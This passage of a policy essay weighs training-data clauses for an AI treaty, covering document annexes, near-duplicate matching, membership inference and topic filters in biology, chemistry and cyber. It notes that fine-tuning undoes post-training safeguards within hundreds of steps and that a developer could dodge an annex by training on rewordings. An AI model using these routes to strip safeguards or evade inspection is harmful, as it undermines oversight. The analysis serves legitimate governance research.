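If that account is right, a developer could leave out every exercise in breaking into computers and still end up with a model that is very good at it. But even without dedicated training, a broad corpus of code and web text presumably includes textbooks on computer security and reports of old flaws. To know how much of the skill can be derived from ordinary programming, someone would have to train a similar model without that material and compare the two. Until then, Anthropic's account is good evidence against relying on a ban on security exercises, but weaker evidence against a ban on security literature.

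Outside observers have confirmed at least part of the claim about Mythos Preview's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute judged it a step up from earlier models, and observed it carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when told to do so and given network access. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated, partly because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But if a competitor's model reached a similar level at around the same time, the skill more plausibly came from a general improvement in coding than from a special dataset at one company.

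Code also suits long derivations because a model can easily check its work. The unchecked twenty-step argument described earlier, with each step 90 percent reliable, had only about a 12 percent chance of being right. Suppose the model can instead test each step and has up to three attempts at it. If the tests catch every mistake and the attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and all twenty succeed about 98 percent of the time. Real tests miss some mistakes, but the improvement is large enough that imperfect tests would still help considerably.

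The derivability objection is strongest for code, because the premises are often public and the tests run on the same computer as the model. A model cannot derive private information, such as the source code of a closed program or the layout of a particular company's network. It has to get that information from the user or by probing the target, and a rule about training content has little effect on either.

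### Chemistry

The best-known demonstration in chemistry is older and used specialised software rather than a general-purpose model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals has software that proposes new drug molecules, and it used toxicity data to steer the software away from dangerous ones. A conference of the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, prompted Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*) to steer it towards toxicity instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including both known chemical weapons and new molecules.

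According to Analytics India Magazine, the known nerve agents the software produced were not in its training data. If so, a document clause or topic clause listing those agents would have given the company nothing to delete. The company could have deleted the toxicity data, but the software needed some of it to avoid proposing harmful drugs. A user can make a small change to a model that recognises and avoids poisons so that it looks for them instead.

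The strongest part of the demonstration is that the software produced known weapons. Chemists already know these molecules are toxic, so the software had evidently learned something real. The evidence for the new molecules is much weaker, because the toxicity figures that Urbina and colleagues report are predictions, which tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data.

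The candidates have to be checked in a laboratory, and one that could make and test a candidate a day would need about 110 years to get through the list. The list also leaves out how to make the molecules and whether they would survive storage. In chemistry, then, the objection is quite strong against a clause meant to keep models from naming dangerous molecules, but much weaker against a clause aimed at production, which requires materials, equipment and practice as well as information. A general-purpose model might still help with production by explaining published methods, but that is more retrieval than derivation, and filtering is more likely to work against it.

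### Biology

When Treutlein and colleagues designed their experiments, they worried that a model might infer a redacted fact about pathogens from hints in, for instance, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. But their tasks involve geography, coins and arithmetic, where a few exact rules connect the evidence to the answer. Biology has fewer such rules, so it is risky to assume the results apply there.

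A harmless example is an enzyme for washing powder that consists of a chain of 100 amino acids. Each position could hold any of 19 other amino acids, so there are 1,900 ways to make a single change and about 1.8 million ways to make two changes at once. If a laboratory had published measurements of how every single change affects the enzyme's ability to work in cold water, and these effects added up, a model could calculate the result for every pair. But in real proteins, one change often alters the effect of another. When that happens, the result for the pair cannot be derived from the single-change measurements, however well the model reasons.

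A model trained on measurements from many similar enzymes may learn to predict some of the interactions. Models can therefore derive more as laboratories publish more data. As with the trial of fish oil, a ban on training with a result can work only until models can predict that result from other data.

Biologists also depend on practical laboratory skill. A model can explain how to keep a yeast culture free from contamination, but a beginner who follows the explanation will probably spoil a few cultures before getting it right. Good advice may help the beginner learn faster, especially if they can describe what went wrong and ask again. Tests of what a model can deduce will not measure how much faster, because that also depends on the beginner.

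## Naming forbidden documents

Some results cannot be derived and must be measured, and sometimes only one or two documents report them. The simplest way to keep such a result out of a model is to list those documents in an annex and forbid developers from training on them.

There is a good case for a clause that names forbidden documents, because it is the only kind that lets a developer and an inspector settle compliance by comparing two files. If they apply the same matching rule, they will get the same answer, and neither needs to understand any chemistry. The clause also removes very little ordinary science from the training data. A thousand listed papers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, or one millionth of a corpus of 10 trillion.

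### Compiling the annex

Internet companies have shared lists of forbidden files for years. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group, runs a database that helps its members recognise terrorist material. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that the database had focused on images and videos from groups on a United Nations list, and that GIFCT would add publications flagged by a UN initiative and by the Five Eyes intelligence partners. According to GIFCT (2022), experts help choose which attackers' manifestos to include, using set criteria. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) counts about 370,000 items in the database, of which only about 200 are texts from PDFs.

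States could compile an annex of weapons papers in a similar way, with governments nominating documents and a panel of experts deciding which to include. But the governments best able to recognise a dangerous paper are probably those with experience of weapons programmes, and by nominating papers they would reveal to other governments which ones they consider important.

There is also a precedent in AI training. LAION, a non-profit, publishes a huge dataset of links to captioned images, and Stanford researchers found that some of the links led to suspected child abuse images. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version after comparing the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that it removed 2,236 links. A list suits that purpose because the images themselves are prohibited. It suits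 weapons manuals less well, because the danger is in their content, which someone can reword.

### What counts as a copy

The specimen clause forbids training on a listed text "or on a copy of one", so the annex needs a rule for recognising copies. The strictest rule compares *cryptographic hashes*, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from files. Identical files have the same hash, but adding one comma to a file changes its hash completely. Under this rule, a listed paper with a new page header would not count as a copy, so the clause would not forbid training on it.

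*Near-duplicate matching* tolerates small changes. A program splits each document into overlapping runs of n words, known as *n-grams*. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, their *Jaccard similarity* is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

or the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses runs of five words and treats two documents as duplicates if J is above 0.8 and a second measure, based on how many edits separate them, is also above 0.8.

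Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called *MinHash*. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is J. The program repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the results into b bands of r numbers, and flags a pair of documents if they agree on all the numbers in at least one band. The chance of flagging a pair is

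1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of 4. By the formula, this flags 99.98 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 64 percent of pairs at 0.5. The program then calculates J exactly for the flagged pairs and keeps only those at 0.8 or above. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses 9,000 numbers per document, which gives a 99.4 percent chance of flagging a pair at 0.8 and a 76 percent chance at 0.75.

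Light editing can bring a copy below the 0.8 threshold. If an editor changed one word in every 20, each change would break five of the five-word runs, leaving three quarters of them intact. J would be 75/125, or 0.6, so the edited paper would not count as a copy.

Developers use another method to keep test questions out of training data, because a model that has already seen the questions gets an inflated score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing any training document that contained at least 30 percent of the 13-token runs in a test sample. This rule would suit an annex better because it finds a listed paper even inside a long volume of other papers.

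### One listed paper

Suppose the annex lists a 6,000-word paper about an enzyme for washing powder, and 60 documents in the corpus draw on it. The counts in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the edited copies differ from the paper in one word in 100, which gives a J of about 0.9, and that the translations, summaries and rewordings share no run of 13 words with it.

| Documents in the corpus | Number | Same hash | J of 0.8 or more | 30% of the paper's 13-word runs | Any shared 13-word run |
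|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lightly edited copies | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Conference volumes that include the paper | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Articles that quote 100 words of it | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Reviews and summaries | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translations | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine-written rewordings | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 30 |

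Thirty of these documents contain the paper's whole content, and the 30 percent rule finds 12 of them. Removing every document with any shared run would also catch the 18 articles with quotations, but no more versions of the whole paper. It would also remove papers that have nothing to do with enzymes, because many journals print the same competing interests declaration, which is longer than 13 words.

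### Rewordings and translations

Real corpora contain many documents that such rules miss. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts that gave away the content of programming tests in different words. They then applied standard matching rules to the pairs of test problems and texts they found. For problems from the CodeForces programming contests, the best single rule removed 6.5 percent of the pairs, and all the rules together removed 10.9 percent. For a set of simpler problems, all the rules together removed 0.6 percent. The texts had also passed the filtering that Olmo's developers applied to the corpus, which may have already removed some of the easy cases.

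Models can learn as much from a reworded text as from the original. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the questions in a reasoning test called MuSR. The model's score rose by about 20 percentage points whether they used the original questions or reworded ones. The model got better at one kind of puzzle, so the result may not carry over exactly to facts in a scientific paper.

Developers also produce translations in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes about a trillion tokens of machine-translated training data across 36 languages. A developer could remove a listed paper from the English part of a corpus and then restore a translation of it by adding a dataset like this one.

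Lowering the similarity threshold helps only a little. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a training dataset, reports that removing duplicates at 80 percent similarity cut it from 2 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion. A threshold of 40 percent left 1.3 trillion and began to catch duplicates in different formats. Those figures cover duplicates of anything in the dataset, so matching against an annex of a thousand papers would remove far less. Even a low threshold would miss a translation, which shares almost no words with the original.

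A developer could search by meaning instead. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then had a language model judge the closest matches. Converting 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100 chips. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is roughly 40 terabytes, so converting it would take about two and a half days on 1,000 such chips. That is affordable for a company that trains models on thousands of chips for months.

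Relying on a judge makes the prohibition less definite. In the researchers' own check, the judge missed 30 percent of the partial matches for CodeForces problems and wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that did not match. Two judges could disagree about the same paper, and the developer and the inspector would again argue over what a text is "about".

### Updating the annex, and hiding it

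The panel can list a paper only after it has been written and somebody has noticed the danger. If the panel met every six months, developers could use a paper published the day after a meeting until the next one. By comparison, the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse images, updates its list of web addresses twice a day, according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*. But a large training run takes months, and a developer cannot easily remove a document halfway through. The fairest solution is probably to apply the annex as it stood when the run began, which means accepting that some finished models will have been trained on papers listed since.

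Publishing the annex would also give anyone who wanted to build a weapon a reading list. Naming notorious manuals would reveal little, but the valuable entries are obscure papers whose importance few people have noticed, and these would help such a reader most.

Publishing hashes instead of titles may not keep the titles secret. A German federal department kept a list of websites it considered harmful to young people. Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) reports that most of the department's wider index was public, but search engines and makers of internet routers received the website list as hashes. Officials did not want to give people a concentrated list of illegal sites, according to Motherboard's *Germany Is Threatening the New Geocities Over a Secret Censorship List*. An activist still recovered about 3,000 addresses, and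 said in *Interview with BPjM-Leaker* that first-semester computer science homework is usually harder. One way to recover the addresses is to hash known web addresses and check which results are on the list.

A better hash function would not have solved the problem, because anyone can guess the possible inputs, though Motherboard's article puts some of the blame on outdated functions. Published papers are just as easy to guess. A collection of 100 million papers at 50 kilobytes each is 5 terabytes, which a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second would process in under three hours. A developer would identify every listed paper in the corpus just by running the filter, as the clause requires.

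The treaty's agency could keep the list secret and do the filtering itself. A developer would submit a corpus and get it back with some documents removed, but couldn't avoid those documents in the next dataset or dispute a mistake. German lawyers were in a similar position. Motherboard reports that courts refused to let them see the German list, and that the activist knew of no legal way to challenge it. Outside review would help somewhat, although reviewers who saw the list still couldn't tell developers what to leave out. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, for example, describes how GIFCT had a research consortium recommend ways to make its database more transparent and accurate.

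### What it means to train on a document

Even with a public annex and complete records, "trained on this document" has no single meaning. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition, in which a text is a *member* of a corpus if it shares at least one n-gram with any document in it. Membership therefore depends on the choice of n. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters and Llama 3's for shared runs of eight tokens. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, uses runs half as long as the text being checked, unless that text is very short.

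Liu and colleagues tested how well such definitions match what a model can reproduce. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Then they collected 50-token passages for which a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the other 25 exactly. They deleted those passages from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch, and tested it on the same passages.

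Deleting only exact copies still left the new model able to complete up to 40 percent of the passages. Deleting any text that shared a run of five tokens with a passage reduced this to about 1 percent, but also removed about 31 percent of the corpus.

For every passage the researchers looked up, they found near-duplicates that had escaped the filter, so the models had not worked the passages out by deep reasoning. Many passages were standard wording from websites, and those that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A rare scientific paper would have far fewer near-duplicates, so 40 percent is probably much too high an estimate for an annex. But the result shows that a model can recite a listed passage even when its developer has followed the matching rule perfectly.

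A dishonest developer could exploit this definition. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered versions of a text that shared no n-gram with the original, and the models learned to complete the original. Larger models generally did better. The researchers attribute this weakness to the definition, which ignores information used to prepare the data. For example, a developer might have another model turn a listed paper into a thousand quiz questions and train only on those. Drafters could extend the clause to "anything made from" a listed text, but the inspector would then need to know how the developer made the data and could not rely on comparing two files.

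### Telling from the model

An inspector without access to the corpus might try *membership inference*, which means examining a trained model to tell whether a particular text was in its corpus. Most methods rely on a model's tendency to predict text from its corpus slightly better than similar text from elsewhere.

The slight difference is hard to detect. Researchers score these tests by the chance that a test ranks a random text from the corpus above a random text from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, and the best averaged 0.68. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no test did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Shi and colleagues also had trouble finding texts that were definitely not in the corpus. They accepted a text only if less than 20 percent of its 13-token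 runs appeared anywhere in the training data, and no candidate from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, passed.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested the method under favorable conditions. They repeated the last part of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training with some documents swapped in, choosing by coin toss which document of each matched pair to include. They could then compare the result with an almost identical model that had never been trained on those documents, which no real inspector would have. Their main test still identified only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had been trained on once, when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of those it had not been trained on.

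Suppose an annex lists 1,000 papers and a developer has trained on ten of them. At those rates, the test would on average flag 0.4 of the ten papers and about ten of the other 990, so roughly 96 percent of the flagged papers would be ones the developer had not trained on. More refined versions of the test did better, and most papers became detectable once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times.

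The method is much more promising for a whole annex. With 13 matched pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model had trained on the group. An inspector who had only an earlier published version of the model would need 87 pairs. The method could expose a developer who had ignored the annex completely, provided the inspector had similar papers that were certainly not in the corpus. But the experiment covered only one fairly small model.

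The same experiment illustrates a more basic limit of listing documents. The altered model also became better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen, apparently because it had trained on similar papers. This gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from including a particular paper in training. Much of it may reflect style and vocabulary, but a model presumably also learns some of a paper's subject from related papers, which a document clause leaves in the corpus.

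To make Swanson's idea about fish oil impossible to derive, a panel would have had to list his own paper and every article that reported, for example, the effects of fish oil on blood viscosity and platelets. Those were ordinary medical articles, and the panel would have had to add an entry each time somebody repeated one of the findings.

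## Naming forbidden topics

A topic clause names a subject and leaves developers to work out which documents belong to it, so the drafters don't have to find every dangerous paper. The UN Security Council took a similar approach in 2016 to restrict what human students could be taught. Paragraph 17 of resolution 2270, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), requires every member state to prevent "specialized teaching or training" of North Korean nationals in disciplines that could contribute to the country's nuclear activities or its means of delivering nuclear weapons. It names advanced physics, advanced computer simulation, geospatial navigation, and nuclear, aerospace and aeronautical engineering, and ends with "related disciplines". Later that year, paragraph 10 of resolution 2321 added advanced materials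 science and advanced chemical, mechanical, electrical and industrial engineering.

The list covers most of an engineering faculty. It grew partly because North Korea kept testing weapons. The UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2017) describes both resolutions as responses to an unprecedented number of nuclear and missile tests. UN experts have also reported that North Korea may be using students abroad to obtain weapons technology, according to The Statesman's *North Korea at final stage for nuclear test, made progress in missiles*. The resolutions' wording probably also made the list longer. A missile needs alloys, motors, electronics and a factory, so nearly every branch of engineering "could contribute" to one. Under that test, the Council would have struggled to justify listing aeronautical engineering but not materials science.

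The ban's breadth also did very little harm to the other member states, because the ban covers only one country's nationals and universities can still teach everyone else. A clause on training content would affect every user, so if Annex B copied the Council's list, nobody could get help with advanced mechanical engineering from a general-purpose model.

The European Union wrote the ban into its own law. The text on the legal database Better Regulation repeats both lists of subjects and directs member states to "exercise vigilance and prevent" the teaching, and to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. However, it refers to disciplines that "would" contribute to the weapons programme, which, read literally, is narrower than the Security Council's "could". Neither paragraph explains what makes a subject "advanced". A university can decide that for each applicant by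 reading a course description and asking questions, but an AI developer would need a program to decide it for hundreds of millions of documents.

### Turning a subject into a filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program in detail. The researchers wanted to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon, and used a fairly harmless body of related knowledge as a substitute.

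The researchers started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had collected for an earlier benchmark. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the papers and listed technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. According to an appendix, only 15,231 of the papers supplied terms. What they call the *strong filter* removed any document containing two or more of the listed terms. The word list alone removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main pre-training corpus and 9.36 percent of a smaller, more carefully chosen collection for the last stage of pre-training.

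A word list can't distinguish a virology paper from a news story that mentions a virus a few times, so the researchers trained a *classifier*, a small language model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the topic. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including the experts' papers, other papers on general biology, and web pages that Llama had labelled. The experts had collected only scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the topic in other forms.

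Their *weak filter* still used only the word list on the main corpus. But in the last stage, the researchers ran the classifier on each document the word list had flagged and removed only those the classifier also flagged. That reduced the removals at this stage from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Even running the classifier on flagged documents at both stages, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

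### What the filtered models did not know

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tested them on WMDP-Bio. This is a proxy benchmark, meaning that it tests harmless knowledge thought to go along with dangerous knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each, written by experts, on six topics:

- virology with both peaceful and hostile uses
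- biological weapons and terrorism
- methods for editing the genes of viruses
- pathogens that could cause pandemics
- viruses as carriers for genes
- a mixed group of historical, technical and practical questions about how such work becomes accessible to more people

One sample question in the benchmark is which virus-based carrier efficiently delivers genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells. Anyone working on gene therapy could face the same question, which shows how close the benchmark is to ordinary medicine.

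WMDP-Bio measures a model's knowledge of such facts, not its ability to help anyone make anything. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full set, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. The first drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second does not present the options together, and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either version. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

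| Filtering | Options shown | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier review at both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored slightly above or below chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology, though they warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. The classifier's review barely weakened the protection, so the strong filter had probably removed many documents for no benefit.

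They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the experts' papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Attackers can usually undo those safeguards within several hundred steps. This matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can fine-tune them.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They think good data would be harder to obtain, because building the benchmark and its collections of papers reportedly cost more than $200,000. That cost might stop an amateur but would not stop a government that had decided to break the agreement.

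The filtered models could also use prohibited knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. This result supports the tiger argument, in which a user restores a missing concept by typing its definition. *Circuit breaking*, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, blocked these answers, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

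This weakness can be useful to a company that controls access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a restricted library for trusted users only. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model with the virology it needs, while the public model would still lack that knowledge. The researchers also point out that if a search engine can find the dangerous text, a person can read it without the model, so the model may add little.

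The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* overstates its result in the title, because the models failed to answer factual questions and never attempted a dangerous task. Judging by the sample questions, many of the missing facts are laboratory observations, which a model is least likely to derive from the remaining data. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep recorded facts out of a fairly small model, but much weaker evidence that it can keep a stronger model from reaching conclusions by reasoning.

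O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim about filtering to precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere in the training data. A topic clause about weapons would at least target the kind of content that filtering suits.

### Removing words instead of documents

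A long article about a footballer may contain two sentences on his knee surgery. If surgery were the forbidden topic, a document filter would have to discard the whole article or keep those two sentences. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of French in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden topic and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the closest neighbouring subject. Their classifier labelled each token in the corpus as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text as context, but the model was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder.

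Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. With placeholders, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computation. The model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, although even the largest was tiny by current standards.

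According to Rathi and Radford, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that document filtering was effective against knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements about filtering from several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Drafters therefore cannot assume that two companies that claim to filter the same topic are removing the same things.

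Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to filtering in *DETER*, again with medicine as the forbidden topic. They first removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20 percent of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent (training in reverse) on some of the removed documents.

To test the defence, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Among their largest models, with about 1 billion weights, a model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, with reverse training. Reverse training also somewhat worsened the model's performance on biology questions, though less than token filtering did at that size.

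The figure for filtering alone is surprisingly low, about the length of the 200-page manual in the earlier example, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted retraining on 305 million tokens. But the two experiments measure different things. A model can improve its predictions of medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, which would not help it much with factual questions. The models also differed in size and subject. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's result is a good reason not to assume that every filtered model is hard to retrain.

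The specimen topic clause would also forbid reverse training. It forbids developers to train a general-purpose model "on material about" a listed weapon, and Glarou and Jaggi's method trains on exactly that material in order to suppress it. An exception for training meant to remove knowledge would solve this drafting problem, but it would give developers who claimed it a legitimate reason to keep a collection of forbidden documents next to their training systems.

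### Marking the dangerous text

A different proposal is to leave the forbidden sentences in the corpus and label them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) begins its case for this with how closely dangerous science resembles ordinary science. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) makes the same observation. Defensive and hostile work share technical vocabulary, and a model's earlier layers represent them in similar ways.

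Lee and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of hazardous questions from WMDP-Bio with those of ordinary virology questions and found considerable overlap. When they reduced the representations to two dimensions, 43 percent of the ordinary questions fell inside the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous ones. They argue that a model needs to know the dangerous answers to tell which questions to refuse.

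One method inserts a special token before each hazardous sentence during further pre-training, then trains the model to give the hazardous answer when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. Users never get the token, so the model refuses their hazardous questions. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2 to 17.9 percent, which is below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model also refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 for a model trained only to refuse.

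Some evidence suggests that knowledge makes refusals more precise. Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the training data and found a moderate correlation between how much a model still knew and how selectively it refused. But Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, possibly because refusing all medical questions is easier than refusing only some virology questions. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with filtering, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

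Marking is a poor basis for an agreement between states, even if it works for a company's chatbot. The prohibited knowledge stays in the weights, so the protection depends on the provider keeping the weights to itself. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not consider an adversary who holds the weights, but a government that runs its own model holds them from the start.

Marking also requires a definition. Lee and colleagues score each sentence by its similarity to two groups of keywords and mark it if the score exceeds a threshold. When they applied this rule to the papers that experts had collected as examples of the hazardous topic, it marked only 40.5 percent of the text as hazardous.

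### Two million innocent documents

Filters make mistakes, and when the forbidden topic is rare, even a good filter mostly removes permitted documents. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 0.1 percent, or 100,000, are prohibited. A filter has 95 percent *recall*, meaning that it catches 95 percent of the prohibited documents, and a *false positive* rate of 2 percent, meaning that it also removes 2 percent of the permitted ones. It will remove

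0.95 × 100,000 = 95,000 prohibited documents

and

0.02 × 99,900,000 = 1,998,000 permitted ones.

The filter discards 21 permitted documents for each prohibited one it removes, and it still leaves 5,000 prohibited documents in the corpus.

The developer can raise the threshold so that the filter removes only documents it rates as more likely to be prohibited, or can send every flagged document to a second classifier. The table compares these options using invented error rates. In this example, the second classifier catches 95 percent of the prohibited documents it receives and wrongly flags 10 percent of the permitted ones, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's.

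| Filter | Prohibited documents left in | Permitted documents removed | Prohibited share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 2% false positives | 5,000 | 1,998,000 | 4.5% |
| Higher threshold: 80% recall, 0.2% false positives | 20,000 | 199,800 | 28.6% |
| First filter plus a second classifier | 9,750 | 199,800 | 31.1% |

The second classifier is better than the higher threshold because it leaves in half as many prohibited documents for the same loss of permitted ones. Real classifiers do worse because they tend to make the same mistakes as each other, such as confusing news about an epidemic with laboratory work on one.

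Losing 2 million documents out of 100 million would affect some subjects more than others. If the corpus had 4 million permitted documents on biology, and three quarters of the false positives were among them, the model would lose 1.5 million, or more than a third, of those documents but almost none of its poetry.

O'Brien and colleagues think their filters probably have high false positive rates. Random samples of what the weak filter removed include a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. These samples come from the version that included the classifier's review, which should have had fewer false positives.

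They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a random sample of 10,000 documents contains about ten prohibited ones, too few to tell 95 percent recall from 80 percent with any confidence. A developer could sample from the documents that a word list had flagged, where prohibited ones are more common, but that sample would miss any that used none of the listed words.

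### The definition a developer would actually follow

The wording of a topic clause would determine very little of what a filter removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, experts chose some papers, a language model extracted words from them, a classifier learned from the papers and other examples, and the researchers picked a threshold. The weak filter removed any document flagged by the word list if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.0105. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut removals from the data for the last stage of training from 4.96 to 2.02 percent. In the main corpus, the word list alone removed 8.42 percent, about nine times the 0.94 percent removed when the classifier was added at the higher threshold. A developer could defend any of these filters as a reasonable reading of the same topic.

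O'Brien and colleagues took performance on WMDP-Bio as their target and openly left aside the harder question of where acceptable knowledge ends. That is reasonable in an experiment, but an agreement would need an answer. Its drafters could attach a classifier and a threshold to the text so that everyone removed the same documents. The clause would then be a procedure clause, because it would require everyone to run a stated filter.

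A classifier that everyone had to use would create its own problems. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only on English text, and they suspect that this contributed to its mistakes on translation exercises. It removed, for example, a set of French translations that mentioned drought monitoring. States that publish their science in Chinese, Arabic or Russian would have good reason to object to such a filter. A public classifier would also let anyone score a library of papers and read the highest-ranked ones first. False positives would slow the search because the reader would have to go through many harmless papers, but a better classifier would produce fewer of them.

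If the classifier stayed secret, developers would not know what they could train on. The Council's list is public, but it relies on the word "advanced", which nobody can turn into a computable test. A sensible compromise might be for the annex to include a few hundred harmless example documents on each side of the line between permitted and forbidden material, in several languages, with reasons. Developers could test their own classifiers on them, and honest developers would at least make similar choices. The examples closest to the line would be the most useful but also the hardest to publish safely.

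None of this determines how wide a forbidden topic should be. Swanson's discovery about fish oil and Raynaud's disease shows why the width matters. In 1985, a ban on the topic "fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease" would have removed nothing from the corpus, leaving all four findings in place. A ban on "the properties of blood" would have blocked the idea by removing much of a medical specialty.

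A ban on "Raynaud's disease" would have worked better than either, because it would have broken both arguments for the treatment by removing the findings about Raynaud's patients. It would also have harmed people with the disease. A topic clause can stop a derivation when every route to the conclusion passes through one subject that the states can do without. But the drafters need to know the routes to choose that subject, and in 1985 nobody would have thought to put Raynaud's disease on a list.

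## Nuclear weapon design: a law that covers knowledge whatever its source

The US Atomic Energy Act, which dates from 1946, is the best-known attempt to forbid knowledge that people can work out for themselves. It is more ambitious than a topic clause, which specifies the documents developers should leave out of a corpus, because it restricts the information itself. The US government reads the Act as covering even an idea that nobody has ever written down, thought of by someone who has never seen a secret document.

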